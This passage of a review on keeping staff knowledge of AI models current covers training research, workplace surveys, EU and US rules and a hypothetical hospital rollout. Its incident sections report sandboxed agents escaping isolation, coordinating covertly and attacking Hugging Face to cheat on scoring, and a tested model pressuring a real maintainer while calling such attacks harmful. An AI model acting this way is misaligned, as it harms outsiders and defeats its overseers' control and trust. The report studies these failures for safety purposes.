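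There is little direct evidence that worked examples help. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about new models, recommends presenting releases with concrete uses. It examined how people felt about the releases, but not whether they judged the models more accurately. The side-by-side demonstrations on the board are better evidence that well-chosen examples help, although they involved a much simpler program.

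Practice has the strongest support. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator in at least ten attempts. The researchers gave some people DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3, without telling them which they were using. Users of DALL-E 3 produced closer copies. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' descriptions through DALL-E 3, they got 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people adapting their descriptions to the better model, which they did by trial and error and at every level of skill. Having GPT-4 rewrite the descriptions removed 58% of the improvement.

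No participant in this experiment switched models, so it shows how people learn a model but not how they unlearn an old one. Participants could also compare each attempt with the target picture and see at once how close they were. A doctor reading an AI summary has no correct version to compare it with, so practice on a new assistant would need cases with known answers. The thirty questions that a hospital keeps for testing its assistant could also be used for practice, if staff guessed which ones the new version would get wrong before seeing the results.

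The days after a switch may be a good time for such practice. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 chatbot sessions and found that users settle into fixed ways of phrasing requests within three to five sessions. When 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again. But these users had chosen to switch, and the researchers compared their sessions before and after the switch, so gradual drift could explain part of the difference. More varied phrasing also doesn't show that users had reconsidered which answers to trust.

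### From classifiers to general-purpose models

Bansal and colleagues' main finding should apply to language models, because it depends on people checking only some cases. The size of the effect may be very different, because their players had to learn a rule with two or three visible features, and a language model's errors seldom follow a rule that simple.

Changes to a classifier are also easier to list than changes to a language model. Eyuboglu et al. (2024) compared commercial image-recognition services before and after updates and looked for kinds of images on which the services had become better or worse. A language model accepts any request and may answer the same request differently each time, and many of its answers are neither simply right nor wrong. A compatibility score for a language model therefore applies only to the kinds of cases tested.

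Even a well-defined test score may not carry over from one version of a model to the next. *The Moving Target* (2026) tracked trust benchmark scores across eight version changes in open chat models and found that they moved by 8 percentage points on average. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), changes outside the model, such as redesigned interfaces and altered oversight procedures, can also leave a user's mental model tied to an earlier version of the system.

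Users of general-purpose models also choose what to ask, which makes it harder to judge an update from experience. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, points out that people who have learned not to give a model certain tasks may not discover that its successor can do them. A better model can also have a lower success rate because users give it harder tasks. In Li's invented example, two models each succeed at 90% of routine writing tasks, but the old one succeeds at 30% of difficult tasks and the new one at 70%. The new model's better replies encourage most users to try something difficult next, so its success rate in the second round is 72%, compared with 83% for the old model, whose users mostly stay with routine requests.

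An employer that compared only these overall rates would conclude that the better model was worse. It would also miss that staff were now giving the model difficult work at which it fails 30% of the time, which matters for safety. To avoid both mistakes, the employer would have to record which tasks staff give the model and compare the two versions on the same tasks.

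## Surveys and incident reports from organisations that build or use AI

Few employers record their staff's use of AI in enough detail to make that comparison. Researchers who study workplaces usually ask people what they know and how they work, which costs less. Organisations also publish reports when something goes badly wrong. Unlike most experiments, both sources describe people doing their own jobs with the models they actually had, but neither can show how fast their knowledge goes out of date.

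### What responsible-AI staff do not know

Many technology companies employ people to work on "responsible AI", a broad term for the fairness, privacy, transparency and safety of AI systems. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of this work, dated from 2019 to August 2025. They found that awareness had clearly grown. Many developers in the early studies did not see fairness or transparency as relevant to their work, but most in the recent studies could explain why they matter.

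Practitioners' knowledge has grown less. In more than 120 of the studies, even people whose job was responsible AI often lacked the expertise or training to do it well. Some data scientists did not understand the charts that were supposed to explain a model's decisions, but trusted them anyway and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour. Others ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then picked some to justify the model.

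These people had never learned the rule; they had not forgotten it or kept an obsolete one. A fairness measure still calculates the same thing after a new model comes out, so knowledge of it lasts, and an ordinary course could teach it.

Deng and colleagues also see growing evidence that generative AI has widened the gaps. Staff can check a model that only approves or refuses loans by comparing approval rates between groups, but a model that writes text can produce almost anything, and staff struggle to define a fair output or to say which groups it might harm. Designers and policy officers told researchers that generative models were harder to understand than earlier ones. The review cites five studies for this point and mostly describes practitioners' own impressions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

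The same caution applies to the review as a whole. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with 27 participants on average, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia. A count of 120 papers shows that the problem comes up in almost every setting researchers have studied, but not what share of practitioners have it.

Many of the studies recommend more training, at university and at work. Deng and colleagues conclude that training alone cannot fully close the gaps, and their evidence on working conditions supports this. More than 120 papers also report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than building products. Teams are short of staff and work to deadlines that product teams set. As a result, people who know how to test a system thoroughly often have time only for a superficial check, and a course would not help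 them.

In the review, practitioners also reported trouble maintaining documentation when models changed quickly, and said it was often unclear who was responsible for it. Anyone who plans to keep fast-changing facts on a dated page may face the same problems.

### Ten Copilot users

McKinsey's *Redefine AI upskilling as a change imperative* cites a ten-person study of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. Nine participants agreed that formal training would be useful, but seven ignored the onboarding videos. McKinsey reports these results without giving the sample size.

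Sahni and Chilton (2025) interviewed the ten participants for *Beyond Training* between September and December 2024. Nine used Copilot daily or weekly, and one used it monthly. They averaged more than 22 years of experience in their industries. Even if they had been a random sample, a result of seven out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 40% to 89%.

The other figure is even less certain. The first version of Sahni and Chilton's *Beyond Training* says nine participants acknowledged that formal training would be useful, but a later version says nine acknowledged that it existed. Neither version establishes that nine people wanted formal training.

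Eight interviewees learned by trial and error and six from colleagues, and nobody relied mainly on formal training. Half said they had no time for it. One woman who had attended workshops still did not know what the new features were. Sahni and Chilton suggest that tutorials may become outdated after an update, while tips shared between colleagues stay current.

That is plausible for useful features, since a colleague who finds one has good reason to show it to others. It is less plausible for risks. If Copilot leaves something out of a meeting summary and nobody notices, nobody can warn others about it. One participant noticed such an omission only because they happened to read the notes soon after the meeting. Colleagues also spread mistakes. Another participant described people who hardly used the program because they mistook a counter in it for a limit on their total use.

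One team stopped using Copilot for technical discussions after a single bad experience. Li points out that this kind of habit can keep people from noticing that a later model has improved.

Employers may influence how much workers use AI more than individual habits do. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which firms gave Copilot to randomly chosen workers for six months. Differences between firms explained the largest share of the variation in how much workers used it. Firms varied in how much training they provided, but they must have differed in many other ways too, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of training.

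### Why people's own accounts mislead

Surveying more than ten people would reduce the uncertainty, but it would not help if people misjudge themselves. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,037 American workers for the software company WalkMe. Ninety per cent felt confident using AI, but only 24.6% said it worked on the first try. Someone who expects to correct the first answer may be confident for good reason, so these figures do not show overconfidence, although WalkMe's chief executive, whose company sells a remedy, interprets them that way. A more telling result is that 28.3% admitted to having pretended in a meeting to know about AI, down from 45.2% a year earlier. A manager who asks staff in a meeting whether they understand a new model should allow for the possibility that some will pretend to.

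Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, compared people's expectations with measurements. In three studies with 2,691 participants, they used short tasks such as adding two numbers, checking spelling or naming an Olympic medallist. Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and others did them:

predicted saving = 99.0 − 43.3 = 55.7 seconds

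actual saving = 93.7 − 86.2 = 7.5 seconds

The actual time saving was too small to distinguish from zero. On the easier tasks, people took about ten seconds longer with the chatbot, mostly because they had to write or paste in a request. They predicted their time without AI well, so nearly all of the error in their estimates came from misjudging how long they would take with it.

Participants also used the chatbot more than people expected to. One group said they would use it for 33% of the tasks, while another group, free to choose, used it for 47%. Participants did not correct the error after gaining experience with the chatbot. When Yu and colleagues made some participants do two tasks with AI first, those participants chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started without it. They were also more convinced that it saved time.

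People could do all of these trivial tasks unaided in under five minutes, so the result does not show that AI saves no time on a long report or a large program. The study also measured time and effort, not whether people noticed errors. The result still gives reason to doubt that staff will correct mistaken beliefs about an AI tool simply by using it. Similarly, in one of the experiments on reliance, doctors did not notice that an AI label was worthless, even though they saw the result of every decision.

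Technical specialists may be no better at this. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Because people may use AI to speed up tasks that were hardly worth doing, METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

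METR gives several reasons to doubt these figures. Two of the value questions should have produced nearly the same answer but did not. Excluding METR's own staff and their contacts, who responded much more often, only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures, and was confident that the two whose work it could see had overstated the gain. In an earlier METR experiment, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points.

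METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They know about the earlier experiment, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made their answers more accurate. If so, telling people about a common misjudgement can help correct it. But the employees may have overcorrected, or had different work to do.

Both studies are about speed, and neither covers what people knew about risks. An employer who asks staff how carefully they check AI output should still expect similar errors in the answers, and would learn more by reviewing a sample of their files.

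### Forecasters who changed their minds

Even people who study AI progress full-time have quickly changed their expectations. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The same month, Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* that another forecasting group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

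These revisions show that the forecasters changed their beliefs, not that the earlier forecasts were wrong. The events have not happened, and the new dates may prove less accurate than the old ones. If the AI arrives in 2027, that would not refute a forecaster who gave it a 30% chance, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. To judge how accurate forecasters are, researchers need many forecasts whose outcomes are known.

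The revisions show how quickly a summary of expert opinion can go out of date. By mid-November, a course that quoted the AI Futures Project's earlier view would have misinformed its students about the project's position, even if the earlier view proves right. Keeping up with a field includes changing one's mind when the evidence changes, so frequent revision is not a sign that specialists have fallen behind. Incidents are a better test of whether practitioners are keeping up, because they show what an organisation expected when it had to act on its expectations.

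### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had removed some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on a task, ran in separate sandboxes. Staff assumed the sandboxes would keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company had designed the controls around its understanding of the threat at the time.

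Both assumptions were wrong. Agents used a shared internal service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

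OpenAI had also unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A task that no model has solved may be hard rather than impossible, but OpenAI could have found this warning sign in its own records.

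OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. However, staff had seen several signs of trouble beforehand. The table draws on OpenAI's two accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not grasp what this meant |
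| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced unusual network activity to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After the shared service failed, responders found that someone or something had taken control of it | They took the service offline and closed the known weaknesses, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

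The repair in early July was also based on the assumption that closing the known weaknesses would be enough. By 8 July the agents had found new ones and rebuilt the message board.

Afterwards OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened the isolation of its sandboxes. It also required automated monitoring of models' written reasoning when models at or above a certain capability use tools in training or tests. The company already had such monitors but had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight.

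OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the standard ChatGPT software and instructions. Someone who knows a model well from ChatGPT may therefore have little idea what it will do in a test without that software and those instructions.

### A test that reached a stranger

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month. It was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities with internet access enabled and the model's cyber safeguards disabled. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. The set-up suggests that the testers did not expect the model to attack an outsider.

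The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A tester who had only questioned the model, without observing its behaviour, would have missed the problem.

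Anthropic, the model's developer, published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* the same month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but also wrote more often that they were being tested, which again makes the better results harder to trust.

### Outdated knowledge or poor procedure

Both incidents may have happened because experts' knowledge had fallen behind their models, but a bad procedure or rewards for finishing on time could also have caused them, even if staff knew everything they needed to. The OpenAI case offers the better chance of telling these causes apart, because the company has published a detailed chronology.

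The best evidence for outdated knowledge is the advice of 27 June. The responders knew that agents were using a shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but they may have misjudged what agents like these could do next. With weaker models, the activity might have come to nothing. But there are other explanations. The test was meant to measure how well models could hack, so suspicious activity may have looked like the test working as intended, and staff may also have been reluctant to interrupt it. OpenAI's chronology records the advice but doesn't give the reasons for it.

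The evidence for a failure of procedure is stronger. One team saw the warning signs in May, and responders identified the message board in June, but the leaders in charge in July were not aware of it. A course on the latest model would not have given them that information. OpenAI already monitored agents' reasoning elsewhere, so a lack of knowledge does not explain why it had no such monitoring here. The company says that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

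Similar incidents elsewhere give some support to the other side. Anthropic found three cases in its own test records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. If organisations with different procedures all trusted their sandboxes too much, they may have shared an outdated belief about what models can do. But they also share an incentive to test and release models quickly, which could produce the same pattern.

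Outdated knowledge and poor procedure probably both contributed at OpenAI, but procedure is easier to fix, and a good procedure can protect against gaps in knowledge. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The activity on 27 June was real, so under this rule they would have had to stop the test even if they thought it harmless. The rule still depends on a person or program correctly classifying an alert as most severe, and the judgement behind that classification can become outdated.

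Most of what the public knows about the staff's part in the incident comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues, who work for METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, took no payment and spent six days at the company. But their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, apart from the removals noted in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR wants companies to log incidents like these systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. The findings would be more useful for training if investigators also asked the staff involved what they believed about the model when they made each decision, and why.

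### Whether companies look for risks they have not listed

After an incident, a company should add what it has learned to its risk models, which describe how a danger could turn into harm. Ideally, it would find new risks before they cause an incident. Many AI developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

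The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall with known methods.

Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and do not define a process for detecting others. A company cannot include a new risk in its risk models until it has found it. Staff who follow such a framework may know every listed danger and still be unprepared for an unlisted one, such as agents that organise themselves across separate sandboxes.

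Accountability is also weak. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who might check whether last year's list of risks is still complete. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such changes reflect better knowledge of the risks or lower standards.

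The scores measure what companies promise in writing, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires. Stelling and colleagues looked for the presence of commitments rather than their quality, and some of their scoring relied on judgement. Companies may have revised their frameworks since then, particularly after the incidents of July 2026, so anyone who quotes these scores in a course should first check the current versions.

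## Legal duties and working procedures for keeping staff up to date

AI developers write their own safety frameworks and can weaken them, but European law also requires employers to address what their staff know about AI. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, applies to providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and to deployers, which use them at work, such as a bank or hospital that rents an AI assistant. Neither the Act nor the main American guidance expressly requires deployers to retrain staff when the model changes, so deployers have to plan for updates themselves.

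### The general training duty in Europe

The general duty, in Article 4 of the Act, has applied since 2 February 2025. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025) quotes the original wording, which required providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. The Act never defined what level was sufficient.

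In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed removing this duty from employers. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have required the Commission and the member states only to encourage employers to ensure sufficient AI literacy.

The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is a compromise. The EU published it in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026, and it came into force three days later. Employers still have their own duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but it is weaker, and they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. According to the preamble, a strict duty does not suit every organisation and has burdened smaller firms in particular.

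Neither version mentions model updates. The old wording arguably covered them, because staff who know only last year's model may not have a sufficient understanding of the one they now use. Under the new wording, an employer can more easily argue that last year's course supported its staff's literacy, even if the course described a model the employer has since replaced. The preamble calls for lifelong learning but sets no deadline or trigger. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, which could show what an employer should do after an update.

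Sending staff the new model's manual would probably not be enough. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, written for the old duty, warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". That fits the phishing trials, in which most people closed the training page within seconds.

### Overseers of high-risk systems

Stricter rules will apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to believe it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The 2026 regulation postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring,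 and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as certain medical devices.

Article 26 is a better basis for requiring retraining after an update, although it does not mention such retraining either. An overseer who knows only the previous model arguably lacks the necessary competence. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, so if the provider revises them after an update, someone has to tell the staff. Nobody can know whether regulators will read the duty this way until it applies.

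A change to a system does trigger legal duties in one situation. The high-risk rules will apply to most systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The regulation doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change. If it is, a bank that replaced the model in its credit-scoring system in 2028 would have to make sure its overseers were competent, while a bank that kept its old model would not. That could encourage banks to keep outdated models.

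*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) proposes a clearer rule, under which employers would assess the people who oversee high-risk systems at least once a year, or when the system changes, and record the result. Requirements for everyone else would be lighter and depend on how much their work involves AI. The brief advises against certificates for now, because there is no validated way to measure whether workplace training improves understanding. It also finds no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 requires.

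Knowledge of the law can go out of date too. The brief, dated 25 August 2026, opens by presenting the old wording of Article 4 as current, a month after the new wording replaced it.

### The American framework

The United States has no comparable general duty. In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) published an AI literacy framework as voluntary guidance for employers, colleges and training agencies. The framework is more explicit than European law about keeping courses current. Under "Design for Agility", one of its seven principles, the department writes that AI literacy "cannot be treated as a fixed curriculum" because new capabilities and uses appear every few months while older tools become obsolete.

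The U.S. Department of Labor recommends regularly updating tools, examples and teaching material, and building courses from units that trainers can swap. But it does not link these updates to changes in AI models. A college that revised its course every January could reasonably believe it was following the advice, even if the AI assistant its students used changed soon after each revision.

### Updating when evidence arrives

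Researchers' estimates of catastrophic AI risks also go out of date. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop with 22 experts. They contrast AI with nuclear power, where a landmark 1975 study broke down a possible reactor accident into smaller failures and estimated the probability of each. That method works if engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. General-purpose AI systems operate in such varied conditions that nobody can list every way they might fail in advance.

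The paper reviews several methods, including the Bayesian network, a map of causes and effects with a probability for each link. Analysts can revise the probabilities as new data arrive from benchmarks, real incidents or red-team exercises, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This is a good argument for updating when new evidence arrives rather than waiting for a scheduled review. The paper is about cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but an ordinary employer can use the same arithmetic.

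Suppose a hospital's AI assistant used to leave something dangerous out of one draft letter in 200. After an update, the hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that the new version is four times worse, with one such omission in 50 drafts, and an 80% chance that nothing has changed. The odds that it is worse are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Staff then check 100 randomly chosen drafts and find three dangerous omissions. That result is 14.7 times as likely if the new version is worse:

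new odds = 0.25 × 14.7 ≈ 3.7

Odds of 3.7 to 1 correspond to a probability of 79%, which gives the hospital good reason to warn its doctors at once, even if the next course is ten months away. If staff had found no omissions, the probability would have fallen from 20% to about 5%, and the hospital could have waited for its next scheduled review.

The 20% is a guess, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that well-calibrated estimates are difficult to get from experts. The example also allows for only two possibilities. A larger weakness is that the method depends on someone looking for evidence. If nobody had checked the 100 drafts, nothing would have prompted an update, so an organisation still needs a fixed deadline for checking. Velasco and colleagues' yearly review could provide one.

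### Eight procedures and their support

An employer can choose from eight procedures for keeping staff up to date. The table shows whether the support for each comes from studies of people working with AI, is borrowed from medicine, or rests only on reasoning. No trial appears to have tested any of them while researchers updated a language model that staff were using.

| Procedure | Support | Basis |
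|---|---|---|
| Refresher triggered by a change | Reasoned | Habits learned with an old model can make work with a better one worse |
| Fixed model version with a planned switch | Reasoned | In one experiment, people could not tell whether a model had changed |
| Local test set rerun at each update | Reasoned | An update can add new errors even if accuracy improves |
| Short notice of rules that no longer hold | Direct, but only for systems that did not change | Descriptions of a system's weak points helped people detect errors |
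| Individual feedback on accepted and rejected advice | Borrowed from medicine | Feedback typically improves practice by a few percentage points |
| Named local expert | Borrowed from medicine | Feedback had larger effects when a respected colleague was involved |
| Prompts inside the work tool | Direct but limited, and borrowed from medicine | One trial with doctors using ChatGPT, and many trials of on-screen reminders |
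| Limits on what depends on staff judgement | Reasoned | Trained people still miss many errors |

An event-triggered refresher is training that staff receive when, for example, the model, its settings or the tasks they give it change, or an incident reveals something new. In the earlier illustration of forgetting, moving four yearly sessions to the days when the model changed raised the average share of usable knowledge from 56% to about 76%. Course writers who have noted when to recheck each lesson will know when a refresher is due. A notice may be enough if only a fact has changed, but staff probably need practice to recognise a new kind of error.

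These procedures only work if the employer knows when the model will change. Many suppliers let business customers stay on a fixed, dated version until the supplier retires it, which gives the employer time to test the successor. But the supplier may still change the filters around the model, so the contract should require advance notice of those changes too. European law may eventually help. Once its high-risk rules apply, the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its AI model must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. A hospital would benefit only indirectly, through its software vendor.

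A local test set consists of cases from the employer's own work with answers that experts have agreed on. Staff should run the old and new versions on the same cases, several times each because answers vary, and look for errors that only the new one makes. Rare errors require far more cases. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of an error that occurs once in 200 answers, staff would have to check:

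answers needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.995) ≈ 598

If an expert took three minutes over each answer, the work would take about 30 hours. A small employer could share it with other employers that use the same product, although the product may make different errors on each employer's tasks.

The notice should state the old rule, the new one, the date of the change and the name of someone who can answer questions.

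That person could be a named expert on the same ward or team. The Department of Labor similarly recommends "peer learning champions" who offer informal support and enthusiasm. For safety, the expert also needs to collect reports of what goes wrong. Colleagues can spread mistakes as easily as good advice, so the expert should see the test results before each switch and be able to report problems directly to whoever can stop the system.

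### A hospital changes its drafting assistant

A hypothetical hospital shows how these procedures fit together. Its 400 doctors write 5,000 discharge letters a month. An AI assistant drafts each letter from the patient's record, and a doctor corrects and signs it. The supplier announces that it will replace the model in ten weeks and retire the old one four weeks after that. The assistant may not count as high-risk under the AI Act if it only drafts letters, so the hospital may have only the general duty to support its staff's AI literacy.

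| Time | Who does what | What the hospital measures |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks before the switch | The IT manager gets access to the new version, and the clinical safety lead runs 200 test cases through both | Errors that disappear and errors that are new |
| Two weeks before | The safety lead writes the notice, and the expert on each ward goes through it with colleagues, who then practise on six drafts | How many planted errors doctors find, and how much correct text they change |
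| First week | Pharmacists compare 400 random drafts with the patients' charts, and ward experts report problems daily | Dangerous omissions in the drafts, and how many remain in the signed letters |
| After three months | The safety lead repeats the checks, and ward experts give each doctor feedback | Whether doctors know the current rule, follow it and still find planted errors |

In the test, the old version gets 170 of the 200 letters right and the new one 180. The new version corrects 16 of the old one's 30 errors but makes six new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 6 would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so the new one is probably better on these cases. The hospital deliberately included many difficult cases, so the score of 180 out of 200 doesn't estimate the new version's accuracy on ordinary letters.

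The six new errors matter more to the doctors than the overall score. In five of them, the letter does not mention that the hospital stopped one of the patient's drugs, so a family doctor relying on the letter might prescribe it again. The old version never made this mistake in the test. Its typical error was to invent follow-up appointments, so doctors had learned to check the appointments and skim the list of drugs. Five such errors are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but warning the doctors takes little effort.

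The notice can be four sentences long: "From Monday the assistant will use a new model. You can no longer skim the list of drugs, so check every stopped drug against the chart. Keep checking appointments, because the new model still lists some that don't exist. Ask your ward's expert if you are unsure."

Each doctor then reviews six drafts from the new version. Two leave out a stopped drug, and the other four are correct. The correct drafts show whether doctors have become better at finding errors or have simply started to change everything.

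The hospital decides in advance what would make it return to the old version during the first week. If the pharmacists find five or more dangerous omissions in 400 drafts, the IT manager will restore the old version, which the supplier is still running. Suppose the old version made one dangerous omission per 200 drafts. If the new version is no worse, the hospital has about a 5% chance of switching back unnecessarily. If the new version makes four times as many, the chance of switching back is 90%. With a sample of 100 drafts and a threshold of three omissions, the hospital would detect the worse version only about a third of the time.

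During the same week, the doctor sees a prompt beside the drug list to compare it with the chart before signing. The pharmacists also compare each draft with the signed letter to see which errors the doctor corrected, and tell the doctor about any that remain before the letter goes out.

After three months, the hospital can identify which kind of failure remains. If doctors still give the old rule, they missed the notice or were not convinced by it. If they know the new rule but the software's records show that they open the chart for only half of the letters, the hospital should look at their workload or the design of the form. If they open the chart and still miss planted errors, they need more practice. The hospital must keep the software's records long enough to make this comparison. For high-risk systems, Article 26 will require deployers to keep logs for at least six months.

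A small version of the staggered trial proposed earlier would show whether the practice drafts were worth the time. Every ward would get the notice and the prompt, but a randomly chosen half would do the drafts before the switch and the other half only after the three-month checks.

### Known answers, planted errors and ignored notices

Staff can get feedback on the advice they accepted or rejected only if someone knows which advice was right. In the hospital, staff can check the chart to see whether a drug was stopped, but not whether a letter describes a cancer patient's outlook well. For questions of judgement, two experienced doctors would first have to agree on an answer, and sometimes they won't. The hospital could limit individual feedback to facts it can check and discuss the rest at ward meetings.

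Even where the answers are known, one doctor sees too few serious errors for feedback on how many she catches to be useful. The average doctor signs 12.5 letters a month, so if one draft in 200 contains a dangerous omission, she will see such a draft about every 16 months. Her feedback should therefore cover something that happens often, such as how many times she opened the chart before signing.

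Planted errors are more frequent, but reviewing them takes time. If 400 doctors each review six drafts at three minutes per draft, the reviews take 120 hours in total. This gives the hospital 800 chances, two per doctor, to see whether a doctor catches an omission, which is enough to estimate the overall rate to within about four percentage points. Two chances are too few to judge an individual doctor, so the results are a poor basis for a performance review.

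Errors planted in real letters could harm a patient if a safeguard failed, and doctors who discovered them might stop trusting the people who run the system. It is safer to use practice files and tell doctors that some contain errors. But people who expect errors look harder, so doctors will probably catch more in these files than on a busy ward. In one resuscitation programme, training scores rose without any improvement on real patients, which is a good reason to keep checking signed letters as well.

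Staff may also stop reading notices if they get too many. The hospital's prompt appears on all 5,000 letters a month, but only about 25 drafts contain a dangerous omission, so many doctors will dismiss it without reading after a few weeks. The hospital could remove the prompt after the first month, or show it only when the chart lists a stopped drug. It could also send notices about updates only when staff have to do something differently, and put everything else on a dated page for those who want the details.

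### When a safeguard does more than training

Howell (2026) argues in *Advancing AI Literacy in the US Workplace* that the risks of AI tools come from inappropriate use and that education addresses them better than regulation. In one of her examples, the consultancy Deloitte included invented citations and footnotes in a report for the Australian government and lost up to 300,000 Australian dollars in fees. In another, a lawyer faced sanctions after filing a ChatGPT-written brief that cited fictitious cases.

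In these examples, a program that looked up every citation before the document left the office could have caught most of the invented ones, even if nobody had taken a course. Besides education and regulation, then, another option is for employers to change the system so that less depends on what people remember and notice.

The hospital could do this with a program that flags any stopped drug in the chart that is missing from the draft. Suppose the 5,000 monthly drafts contain 25 such omissions and 25 other dangerous errors. As in the earlier example of patient summaries, doctors who check 60% of the letters miss 20 of the 50, and a course with the median gain for educational meetings would reduce the number missed to 18.

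Now suppose the program flags 90% of the omissions and doctors act on every flag. Only 2.5 omissions and the 25 other errors would still depend on a doctor's own check:

errors missed per month = 27.5 × (1 − share of letters checked)

At a checking rate of 60%, the doctors miss 11 errors, so the program prevents nine a month and the course prevents two. The program also works as well in the eleventh month after the switch as in the first.

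But doctors may check less once they know a program is helping them. If their checking rate fell from 60% to 40%, they would miss 16.5 errors. Below about 27%, they would miss more than they did without the program, because the program covers only one of the many ways a letter can be wrong. After installing the program, the hospital should therefore keep measuring how often doctors check.

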